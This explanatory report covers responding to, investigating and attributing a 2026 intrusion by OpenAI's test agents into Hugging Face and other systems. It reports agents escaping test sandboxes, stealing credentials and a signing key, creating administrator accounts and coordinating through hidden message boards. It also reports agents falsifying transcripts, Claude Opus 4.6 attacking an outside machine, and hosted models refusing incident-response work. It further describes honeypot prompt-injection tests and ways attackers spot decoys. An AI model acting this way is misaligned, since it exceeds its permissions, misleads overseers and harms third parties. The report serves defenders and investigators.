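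According to Hugging Face's timeline, as relayed by trackr.live, the agents gained administrator access to two clusters within one second of each other, because a single credential opened both. Neither paging nor automation would have helped with this part of the attack. The only defence is to limit in advance what each credential can open.

### Evicting at once or watching first

A defender who acts immediately may deal with only a small part of the intrusion. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned about this in a 2020 joint advisory, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*. Its list of common mistakes includes blocking the attacker's infrastructure or resetting passwords too early. An attacker who notices can switch to other infrastructure and probably has other credentials. The advisory also warns against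 repairing machines before saving the evidence on them.

The argument for evicting an intruder at once is that watching it gives it more time inside. Defenders can sometimes judge this risk with a single human intruder, because the person's behaviour gives some idea of what they want and how careful they are. The risk is harder to judge when the intruder might be a criminal's tool or a stray experiment.

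Watching an intruder is less attractive when many agents work in parallel. According to OpenAI, the agents posted the first production credentials they stole from Hugging Face to their message board within 26 minutes. Other agents then used the credentials and repeated the technique used to steal them. After that, evicting the agent that stole them would have achieved little. Watching that agent would have shown only what it was doing while hundreds of others tried something else, and the longer the defender watched, the more agents would have held working credentials.

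The agencies' warning about tipping off the intruder also applies less strongly to AI agents. A human who realises they have been noticed may go quiet for a month, but hundreds of agents already trying different routes are likely to carry on whatever the defender does. The agencies' warning about resetting only a few passwords applies even more strongly, because any credential the defender misses may be available to every agent.

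The two approaches can be combined. Responders can isolate the affected machines immediately, keep copies to study, and then revoke all exposed credentials at the same time. They can continue to watch with decoys, such as a fake password that opens nothing and raises an alarm when someone tries it. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research systems.

Leaving an intruder connected is risky without a plan for learning from it. OpenAI decided to let the test run on after the alert of 27 June, and the agents kept their access to the store for another eight days, but nobody had chosen this as a way of studying them.

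### Two returns inside OpenAI

There were two tests of eradication on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI rebuilt the package store after the compromise of early July and brought it online at 01:16 on 6 July. At 12:56 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so anyone checking then could reasonably have concluded that the repair had worked.

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuild. They used a different flaw, which neither OpenAI nor the store's maker knew about. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they relied on a foothold from before the rebuild, so the rebuild may well have removed the known footholds. But the new store still connected the agents to the internet, and OpenAI had restarted the same kind of test with the same models.

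Rebuilding the store also could not remove anything the main model had learned from the earlier message board during training. An outside victim faces a similar problem, because an evicted intruder keeps whatever it has learned about the victim's systems and can try again.

Agents returned to the store on 19 July without needing a new flaw in it. Six days earlier, agents had stolen the key that the store used to sign its access tokens. They left an encrypted copy of the key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Agents running on a different internal model found these files and made themselves administrators.

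OpenAI discovered the theft of 13 July only in the investigation that followed, so no clean-up had been attempted before then, but the case shows what responders need to look for. The intruder did not need a hidden program or a secret account because it could use the signing key to make a new administrator's token at any time. Responders searching only for suspicious software could have overlooked a few data files. Replacing the key would have made those files useless to anyone who found them. The episode also shows that one intruder may use an opening made by another, so responders should remove what an intruder leaves behind even when they are sure that intruder has gone.

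### Entering machines that belong to somebody else

The steps described so far all take place on the victim's own systems, but Hugging Face may also have acted outside its own. In the summary that Schneier reprinted, the company mentions a "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", during which it recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked container at Modal.

The summary does not explain how Hugging Face obtained them. The container's owner or Modal may have handed them over or given permission. Or Hugging Face may have been able to connect to the container directly, since the agents had joined it to Hugging Face's private network. Both explanations are guesses, and which one is correct matters legally.

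The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, with no exception for a victim pursuing an attacker. In *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018), the US Department of Justice tells victims not to access or damage a system that appears to be involved in an attack. It warns that doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and that the system may well belong to another victim, as it did in the case of the Modal customer. Other countries have their own laws, and a victim may not know which country a rented machine is in.

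A victim can get the same result lawfully. The owner of a machine can let the victim examine it or shut it down. The hosting company can suspend it under its terms of service. The Act exempts properly authorised investigations by law enforcement, so the police may be able to enter a machine that the victim cannot. All of these take time, which is another reason to rely first on measures the victim can take alone.

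Even with permission to take over the container, defenders could only have slowed the agents down, because the agents were running somewhere else. The agents also had the account at Organization 1, and Forlini reports that, by OpenAI's count, its models had broken into four accounts on four public services.

### Stopping the agents at their origin

Hugging Face could not switch the agents off. It shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI's tests continued for another six days. There is no sign that the agents got back in during that time. Hugging Face had to rely on its own work on credentials and entry paths for protection, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to stop.

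OpenAI's shutdown shows that this can be a lot of work even for the operator. The alarm came at 12:03 on 19 July, and OpenAI stopped the first tests at 17:37. In between, the agents started reading the company's stored secrets (14:43), took full control of an underlying machine (15:59) and created a new administrator account (16:48). Most of the damage OpenAI lists for that day therefore happened after the alarm.

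In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards, and shut down six workloads the agents had started. During the day they blocked the ExploitGym test from running and, as a first measure, cut off all outgoing network access from the research sandboxes. They later removed the package store from that environment.

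Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the persistent model's family was shut down, and the company had locked away the models' parameters. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family still handling a little traffic. This was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI controlled the machines. If copies of a model are running on machines that belong to many different people, nobody has a list of the machines to check.

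OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. The company now uses software to read its agents' written reasoning and actions in training and testing, and aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes of the software detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. The teams paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

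The important change is that the test now stops when staff are unsure, and continues only if they can show that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. On 19 July, the new rule would have paused the tests by 13:03, even if notification had taken the full 30 minutes and the decision another 30. The agents began reading secrets an hour and 40 minutes after that.

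The new rule might have made less difference on 27 June, because a team that takes "it's only the test" as proof of a false alarm would still let the test continue. OpenAI also believes that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

The 30 minutes start when OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alert. OpenAI describes no similar deadline that starts when an outside victim reports an intrusion, and in July the victim recognised the intrusion first.

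## How do investigators recognise an AI agent and reconstruct what it did?

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was behind the July intrusion before it knew whose agent it was. It based this on finding that software was carrying out the actions and that a language model was choosing them.

Automation is usually easy to establish, since nobody performs 7,677 actions by hand in a day. But speed alone doesn't show that an AI agent was involved, because ordinary programs have attacked networks that quickly for decades. Schneier compares the July intrusion with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The worm used no AI model and followed steps its author had written in advance.

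The difference matters to responders because blocking the methods written into a fixed program ends the attack, whereas a model can come up with others. If a model chose the actions, a provider or developer may also have a record of the reasoning behind them.

### Signs that a model is choosing the actions

| Sign | Why it suggests a model | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to errors | After a failure, the intruder changes its approach in a way that fits the error message | A person does the same, and a script can include prepared alternatives |
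| Written reasoning or notes | The intruder leaves plans or comments in fluent prose that no program needs | A person wrote them, had a chatbot write the tool beforehand, or planted them to mislead |
| Response timing | Sensible answers to unexpected questions arrive within a second or two | A script returns a prepared answer, or a person pastes one |
| Traces of a harness | Requests contain tool lists, session history or time limits typical of agent software | Programmers use the same harnesses for honest work, and anyone can copy a harness's name |

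None of these signs is enough alone, but adaptation and speed are much stronger evidence together. An intruder that reacts sensibly to new errors within seconds, for hours on end, is hard to explain without a model, because a person needs time to read and type and a script cannot handle situations its author did not foresee. Recognising a model's involvement is harder when a person pastes error messages into a chatbot and copies back its suggestions, because the log then combines the model's choices with a human's pace.

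Investigators can find genuine traces of a harness and still mistake an ordinary user's agent for an attacker. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a honeypot that posed as a server running language models. Somebody added it to a service offering "free" models, and a real coding agent then sent it a session history, the contents of files, working directories and a list of tools. This is about as clear a view of a harness as an outsider can get, but nothing suggests that the agent was attacking anyone. Its user probably just wanted a free model.

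### Testing intruders with decoys

A honeypot lets investigators test an intruder instead of waiting for it to leave signs. Reworr and Volkov built an early example at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, and described it in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). It imitated a badly secured server that accepted remote logins. They spread it over ten internet addresses in various countries and gave it names that sounded sensitive.

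Reworr and Volkov used a technique called prompt injection, placing instructions for a language model in the login message, some files and the output of common commands. One instruction was to return a made-up command before continuing with the task. An ordinary script would not respond to this, but a curious person might, so they also timed the answers. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person reading and typing. Most bots on the internet were just as fast, so a quick reply could rule out a person but not a script.

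In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, or about one per million attempts. One intruder followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person playing along. Another passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its original instructions when asked.

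A June 2026 copy of the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and three that passed both tests. At its original rate, the honeypot would have recorded that many interactions in about six months. Its traffic must have slowed sharply or stopped well before June 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how common attacking agents are now.

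The method also misses any agent that ignores planted instructions, and developers increasingly train their models to do so. A person who follows the instructions causes a false positive, and a model that takes a long time before each command may be mistaken for a person.

A later experiment relied more on behaviour. According to a summary on daily.dev, a security researcher set up a decoy website, and within hours it received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address. The visitor switched between several tools, picked fake credentials out of comments in the page's code, sent requests in bursts and changed strategy partway through. This would fit an agent that reads, decides and acts in turn. But the address belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users by routing their traffic through shared relays, so some of the variety could have come from different people using the same relay.

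*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that require an intruder to supply something revealing to get what it wants, without using planted instructions. One service releases credentials only after the intruder submits a written explanation of a change, which gives investigators a sample of its writing.

Other traps test the harness. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model sees them, so an intruder's attempt to log in with the masked version shows that software altered the page before the model read it. Investigators can also delay a decoy's response to measure how long the harness waits before timing out.

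Pasquini and colleagues designed these traps to identify particular models and harnesses, and their accuracy figures are for choosing among known agents. Distinguishing an agent from a person is a different task. A human intruder could submit an explanation written by a chatbot, and the sample would look like a model's work.

Attackers can look for decoys too. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues, and in 19% when they didn't. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) proposes that an attacking agent screen machines before connecting, rank those that remain, and stop if a machine looks suspicious after it gets in. Honeypot counts are therefore likely to miss the more careful attackers.

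Defenders can make decoys more convincing by having a language model write the replies. *Honeyval* (2026) found in tests that these decoys largely fooled attacking agents and kept most of them busy for longer than decoys with fixed replies did. It also measured how often the agents mistook a real application for a decoy. Without that figure, an agent that suspected everything would have seemed very good at spotting decoys.

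Most of these decoys cost less to run than the agents attacking them. But an agent can reduce its own costs by writing a short program that sends many requests, each of which needs a separate model reply from the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related approach that lures autonomous attackers into an isolated copy where they can do no harm.

### From alerts to a timeline

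Hugging Face had to recognise its intruder from the alerts its normal security tools produced. It uses a language model to separate likely attacks from daily noise in these alerts, and says that combining several signals revealed the intrusion. Accounts of the later timeline are more critical. noze reports that several tools raised alerts but nobody had a combined view of them during the attack, whereas trackr.live blames the low priority of the combined alert.

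After learning of the intrusion, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents assembled a timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated decoy activity from real effects. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Separating out the real effects was important because the raw log looked worse than what had happened. Most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result, so an investigator who counted deletion commands would have reported damage that never occurred.

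For its fuller reconstruction of 27 July, Hugging Face matched commands in the logs it had retrieved from the hijacked Modal container against records from its own systems. It grouped the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. A command on the container that matches an event on a Hugging Face machine is strong evidence, because an intruder would have had to alter both logs consistently to fake the match.

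Hugging Face could not check every action this way. According to the daily counts, 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered its production systems. For many of these actions, the company had to rely on logs from a machine that the agents controlled.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped Hugging Face decode most of the material the agents had encrypted. Decoding mistakes are fairly easy to catch because the wrong key produces gibberish. According to noze, the agents' messages also included checksums, which show whether a message is intact, and sequence numbers, which can show that a message is missing. Investigators have no comparable check on a model's opinion of what an intruder was trying to achieve.

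### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini reports that they refused a large part of the work. Analysing the logs meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. According to noze, the filters treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

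Hugging Face then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This avoided the filters and kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether smaller companies had the hardware for this, and another replied that a few relatively modest machines would be enough.

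There is a good case for refusing, though it is frustrating in an emergency. The provider sees only some text and an account, and anybody can claim to be investigating an attack. An intruder could submit a failed exploit as evidence and ask why it didn't work. Responders need to know how the attack worked and what it reached, but the same explanation would help somebody repeat it. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

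The case is weaker where attackers can use the same alternative as Hugging Face. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. By that measure, refusals denied attackers only about four months of hosted models' capability gains. That delay helps defenders who are patching their systems, but not a company that is already under attack and cannot get its logs analysed.

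Trusted-access programmes are meant to keep the filters without shutting out defenders. A provider checks a security team's identity and work in advance, then relaxes some restrictions for the team's accounts. This lets the provider base its decision on who is asking, which is easier to verify than the purpose of a piece of attack code. But the check takes time, so the team has to apply before an incident. Intruders also have a reason to steal approved accounts, and one already inside the company may be able to use them. The evidence still goes to an outside provider, so a company that wants to keep it in-house needs a local model as well.

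The METR and Redwood investigators had something close to trusted access, because OpenAI knew who they were and raised their usage limits. They were able to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack transcripts. Hugging Face was using different models from a different company, so their experience does not show that vetting would have solved its problem.

### How far investigators can trust the records

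Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Investigators therefore have to check transcripts against other evidence, even when the developer hands them over unedited.

The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. OpenAI began with about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way cannot show how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected by searching for use of the message board, whatever the agents did there.

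The investigators also had to reconstruct the message board. OpenAI's copy had about 20 million entries, and about 1.2 million of them began with the prefix the agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of files. The investigators pieced them together into about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 separate messages.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to do most of the reading for their investigation. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not notice some of their errors and poor judgements for some time. The agents tended to side with the agent under review and also selected many of the passages that the investigators read, which could make its behaviour look better than it was even if every quotation was accurate. They ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no case of it lying, but they are not confident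 that they would have noticed if it had.

Better instructions reduced some of these problems, but Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They are also less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident.

Even basic facts were easy to misread. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

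Hugging Face faced less risk of deception because GLM-5.2 had played no part in the attack. GLM-5.2 could still have made similar mistakes. Asking a second, unrelated model to analyse the same evidence would expose some errors, although two models can make the same error.

Records that neither the intruder nor the analysing model could alter are a better check. Network flow logs, for example, show which machines exchanged data and how much, but not its content. According to noze, Hugging Face used them to rule out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. They are much less useful for ruling out a small theft, because a password is only a few bytes long and could pass unnoticed in ordinary traffic.

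Another organisation's records can provide a more independent check. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI reported to it on 20 July. The companies had therefore identified the same thefts from separate evidence, which is strong confirmation that the agents had taken those credentials.

The agents also left evidence in public repositories. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, examines more than 500 files that the agents placed there. Investigators can use these files to confirm parts of Hugging Face's timeline without relying on its internal logs. However, HiddenLayer repeats Hugging Face's view that the agent's motive was to obtain the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues came to doubt this view after reading the agents' reasoning.

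## How can an intrusion be traced to a model and its operator?

Tracing an AI agent means answering five questions: which machine the attack came from, which account it used, which harness and model produced the actions, who the operator was, and what the operator intended. An investigator may be sure of one answer without knowing the next. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face could describe the type of harness but not name the model or operator.

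| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Network addresses, connection logs | The victim and the hosting company |
| Which account? | Login records, payment details, the keys used | The company that runs the service |
| Which harness and model? | Tool lists, style of output, request logs | The operator, and the provider of a hosted model |
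| Which operator? | Account ownership, rental contracts, names left in logs | Hosting companies and model providers |
| What intention? | The agent's instructions and written reasoning | The operator, and a provider that keeps the text |

People who traced intrusions before AI agents existed divided the work in a similar way. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan distinguish a tactical level (how the attack worked technically), an operational level (what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker it fits) and a strategic level (who is responsible and why they did it). They argue that attribution is a matter of degree at every level. More time and better evidence reduce the uncertainty, and how certain investigators need to be depends on the stakes. A victim that only wants to know which company to phone needs less certainty than a government preparing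 a public accusation.

The Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013, describes each event in an intrusion as an adversary using a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. These four elements form the corners of a diamond, and an analyst who knows one uses it to look for the others. For example, if attacks on two companies came from the same rented server, the second company may have kept a copy of the attack program that the first one lost.

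The Diamond Model also separates the person who carries out an attack from the "customer" who benefits from it. With an AI agent there may be more parties to separate, because one organisation may have trained the model, another may have written the harness, and a third may be running both. In July there was no customer, because nobody at OpenAI wanted what the agents took.

### Clues that work less well against agents

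Investigators have often traced human intruders by their habits. For example, activity between nine and six in one time zone suggests an office there, but agents don't keep office hours. The busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion was a Saturday. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents chose a weekend on purpose, though an analyst used to human intruders might have concluded that somebody had. The operator's hours can still show in the times when a person steps in, such as when the telecoms attacker typed "Go on", but a victim's logs rarely contain those times.

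Spelling mistakes and comments in a program used to hint at the author's mother tongue, but a model can write fluent English for an operator who speaks none. The operator's own instructions to the model are better evidence, if investigators can obtain them.

Human groups also reuse tools they have built, so finding a known group's program in a new victim's network suggests that group was responsible. But many unrelated attackers now use the same few harnesses, and an agent can write a new tool for each victim. Hugging Face's remark that the intruder seemed to use a security-research harness was reasonable given the evidence, but many researchers, companies and criminals fitted that description.

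Motive is the part of attribution that changes most when the intruder is an AI agent. Investigators usually ask who would gain from an attack, but nobody stood to gain from the one in July. When no person has a motive, the agent's task can serve as a clue instead. The five customer datasets the agents opened all pointed to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and it is hard to think of a thief who would want those and ignore everything else. Asking which organisations were running those benchmarks that week would probably have produced a short list that included OpenAI.

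### How the two companies matched their evidence

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders began with their own network. They found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored at Organization 1 to steal the package store's signing key. They examined the file and identified a single account at Organization 1 where the agents kept their material. The files preserved from that account included Hugging Face credentials, so the responders contacted Hugging Face.

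Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It also said its own investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package store and the same account at Organization 1.

None of these matches is conclusive alone. Two intruders can steal the same credential, and OpenAI claims only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. The login for the Organization 1 account had been in a public archive of leaked text, where anyone could have found it. The hostname is better evidence because an outsider had little reason to know it. The combination is convincing because OpenAI held secrets taken from Hugging Face, Hugging Face held the name of a machine inside OpenAI, and the shared account explains how each company's information reached the other.

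OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname or why it had not settled the matter earlier. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July does not mention it. The name may not have contained the word "OpenAI", or it may have been in material that Hugging Face had not yet decrypted. Hugging Face may also have seen the name and taken it for another victim's machine, which would have been reasonable given how many other people's machines the agents used. These are all guesses, but the answer matters because a victim who had recognised the name could have called OpenAI before agents regained control of the package store on 19 July.

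These matches identified the operator, but OpenAI needed its internal records to determine which model had done what. According to OpenAI, one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the main break-in technique on a different Hugging Face machine, and another read ten protected rows from a dataset. To Hugging Face, both actions would have looked like part of the persistent model's campaign.

Before July, the package store's login records did not reliably identify individual agents even within OpenAI, because many test runs shared one credential. OpenAI lists insufficient attribution of a model's network actions among the risks its controls had been meant to address.

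### What one clue is worth

An invented example shows how such clues add up. Suppose a victim can think of twenty possible sources and considers them equally likely. The probability that one of them, Company A, is the source is then 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

Each new clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue would be if Company A were the source than if somebody else were. Multiplying the odds that Company A is the source by this ratio gives the new odds.

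| Evidence | Odds on Company A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The intruder's style resembles that of A's agents (ratio 3) | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| The same, plus A's private hostname in the logs (ratio 200) | 600 to 19 | 97% |
| The same, but somebody could have planted the hostname (ratio 10 instead of 200) | 30 to 19 | 61% |

A resemblance in style is weak evidence against A, because many agents work in much the same way. The hostname is strong evidence, but only while it seems very unlikely that someone planted it. For example, if there is a 60% chance that A's agents would leave the hostname behind, and a 0.3% chance that it would appear in the logs if A were innocent, the likelihood ratio is 200. If the possibility of planting raises the 0.3% to 6%, the ratio falls to 10, so even a fairly small chance of planting removes most of the hostname's value as evidence.

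Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent. Somebody who planted A's hostname might well have imitated A's style too. The resemblance would then add nothing, and the probability would be 34% (10 to 19). The list of suspects can also be too short. With forty possible sources instead of twenty, the 61% falls to 43%. This is a danger in practice, since neither explanation Hugging Face considered on 16 July involved a developer testing an unreleased model with its filters off.

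The remedy is to look for evidence that a forger could not easily produce. Suppose the victim's stolen credentials turn up in files that Company A's agents saved, and this is 50 times as likely if those agents were responsible as if they were not. The probability that they were responsible then rises from 61% to 99%. OpenAI's responders found evidence of this kind on 20 July, so an internal investigation could settle in a day what Hugging Face had not settled from its own logs.

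### Recognising a model from its output

If the agent carried no identifier, investigators can still compare its output with that of known models in two main ways.

Active fingerprinting identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. In *LLMmap* (2024), Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese sent a set of prompts to applications built on language models and trained a classifier on the answers. With as few as eight questions, the classifier could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. They designed it to work even when the application's hidden instructions are unknown. To use it on an intruder, a defender has to get the intruder to answer, and the decoy services of Pasquini and colleagues are meant to do this.

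Passive fingerprinting identifies a model from text it has already written. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a passage. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal was in word choice, and the patterns remained after another model rewrote or translated the text.

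Both results come from tests with a closed list of candidates that always includes the right answer. In an intrusion, the model responsible may not be on the list. Outsiders had no samples of the persistent model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so no classifier could have identified it. A classifier that always picks a candidate would have picked the most similar model on its list, perhaps one that OpenAI sells to many customers, and investigators might then have looked for the operator among those customers.

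Three other things make the task harder:

- **Changed instructions.** An operator can tell the agent to write tersely or to imitate another model. *LLMmap* suggests that ordinary changes of instructions need not defeat a fingerprint, but that test did not involve an intruder who was trying to hide. The commands in an attack log also contain much less style than a paragraph of prose.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training changes how a model writes and acts. OpenAI's agents of 19 July ran on a model from the same family as its forthcoming Astra but with different later training, so even "which model?" can have a vague answer. Developers also train models on one another's output, which can make unrelated models sound alike.
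- **Mixed models.** One model can plan an attack while another writes the code, as in the system that Google called "exploit_agent". A classifier that treats the log as one author's work may name either model or neither.

An agent's behaviour does little to identify its model either. A volunteer's investigation listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* found that MiniMax models, Z.ai's GLM models and Grok 4.5 had all tried to get round bot checks or registration on a US Environmental Protection Agency site during benchmark runs, apparently without success. An agent that tries to get round a website's restrictions to answer a question could therefore be running on a model from any of several developers.

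Fingerprinting is most useful for identifying which provider a victim should ask. Even after a perfect match, the operator could be any customer of a hosted model, or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight one.

### What providers and developers can see

The provider of a hosted model can see which account used the model and the text that went in and out, but has to work out from these what happened in the outside world.

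That text can reveal a lot. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a propaganda operation whose members used ChatGPT to write social media comments and an internal performance review that set out how they had built and run the operation. OpenAI's investigators found that the review closely matched what the accounts had posted. A victim would never have seen that review. Another operation used ChatGPT to work on a letter addressed to a US senator, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent it.

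Anthropic made the GTG-1002 espionage campaign public in November 2025. ai-era.pages.dev's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an unofficial wiki entry, summarises it as a skilled group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets. Anthropic reported that the operators had persuaded Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and estimated that the model had carried out 80–90% of the work. It could do so because the instructions had passed through its servers. It also found that Claude had sometimes reported having working credentials that it did not have, so the transcripts alone could not show what the intruders had obtained.

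Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It did not publish its evidence, or indicators that other companies could look for in their logs. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting victims or its detection methods. But outsiders cannot check whether the group was behind the accounts or whether the state sponsored the group. State sponsorship is much harder to establish from chat logs.

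A provider also sees only the activity on its own platform. ai-era.pages.dev describes one operator who used two companies' AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Each company would have had only part of the conversation, which could be fully understood only alongside the other company's part. The security company Gambit Security reconstructed the campaign from materials it recovered from the attacker.

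A developer whose own agents may have been responsible is in the best position to trace an intrusion because it should have all the records, but it still has to find the right ones. After the July intrusion became public, Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts of its own tests for cases in which its models had attacked real systems, and found three. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic's staff came across in August while compiling transcripts to share with METR.

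In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable during a hacking exercise by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model determined that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It then left the test environment and targeted someone else's machine. It found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings, stopping only when it reached the run's token limit. Anthropic says it has notified those affected.

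The search found three of the four cases now known, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. Anthropic explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. A list of every outgoing connection from the test machines would be a useful check, because it does not depend on an AI agent reading the transcripts correctly or on anyone's assumptions about which tests had internet access.

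A developer's statement that it found nothing is weaker evidence for a victim than it sounds, at least while the search is new. OpenAI said in September that its own wider review would take months, according to Common Dreams. Common Dreams also cites an Axios report that the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. That figure comes from unnamed sources and covers everything from message boards to sandbox escapes, so it is not a count of intrusions.

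If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider has transcripts to search. Investigators then have to trace machines and rental payments and look for mistakes, as they did before AI agents.

### Attribution from outside

Researchers without access to any company's logs have traced a good deal of agent activity, mostly because it was visible on public websites. The best-documented case is a little-used German-language wiki where agents left about 18,000 posts in May and June 2026, sharing answers to research questions. Most of this was closer to spam than to intrusion, but tracing an intrusion involves the same reasoning. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* gives several reasons, of widely varying strength, for thinking that the agents were OpenAI's.

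The agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone could have used that name, although in June there was little reason to fake it. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service used by OpenAI and many other companies. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from addresses that OpenAI publishes as belonging to ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. These visits are much stronger evidence that OpenAI's models were involved, but the operator could have been an OpenAI customer rather than OpenAI itself.

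Visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI began to appear on 21 June and browsed as people do. The agents almost entirely stopped the next day. It looks as if OpenAI found its own agents and switched them off, but it could also have found a customer's agents and closed the account, a possibility that collusion.wiki considers in general terms. The investigators argue against this second explanation because running agents under more than 3,700 names for six weeks would be expensive, and because OpenAI's filters for customers would probably have blocked some tricks the agents tried. The evidence for an internal test was good but not conclusive until OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

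Others then used the wiki as a reference sample. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reviewed the findings of six sets of investigators, who searched other websites for the same strings of data, the same or similar usernames, and the same obscure questions (about cancer rates in Iowa, for example). One investigator counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and the group that discovered the wiki counted 23. Everyone Reuters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten, though Reuters could not verify each claim.

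A match of this kind links one site to another, and links the site to OpenAI only through the wiki, so its strength depends on how unusual the shared material is. A long identical string left at about the same time is hard to explain by chance, but two companies might show an interest in the same public statistics because they are running the same test. The method will also become less useful over time, because the wiki's contents are now public and anyone who wants an attack to look like OpenAI's work can copy names and phrases from it.

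Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, applied similar reasoning to attempted break-ins in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Agents had been using urlquery.net, a free service that opens a web address for the user and usually publishes the result, so the target saw urlquery's machines instead of the agents'. The researchers found three failed attempts among the published results. They linked two, against the American statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the swarm on the German wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not link the third, against a digital library at the University of New Mexico, to the swarm.

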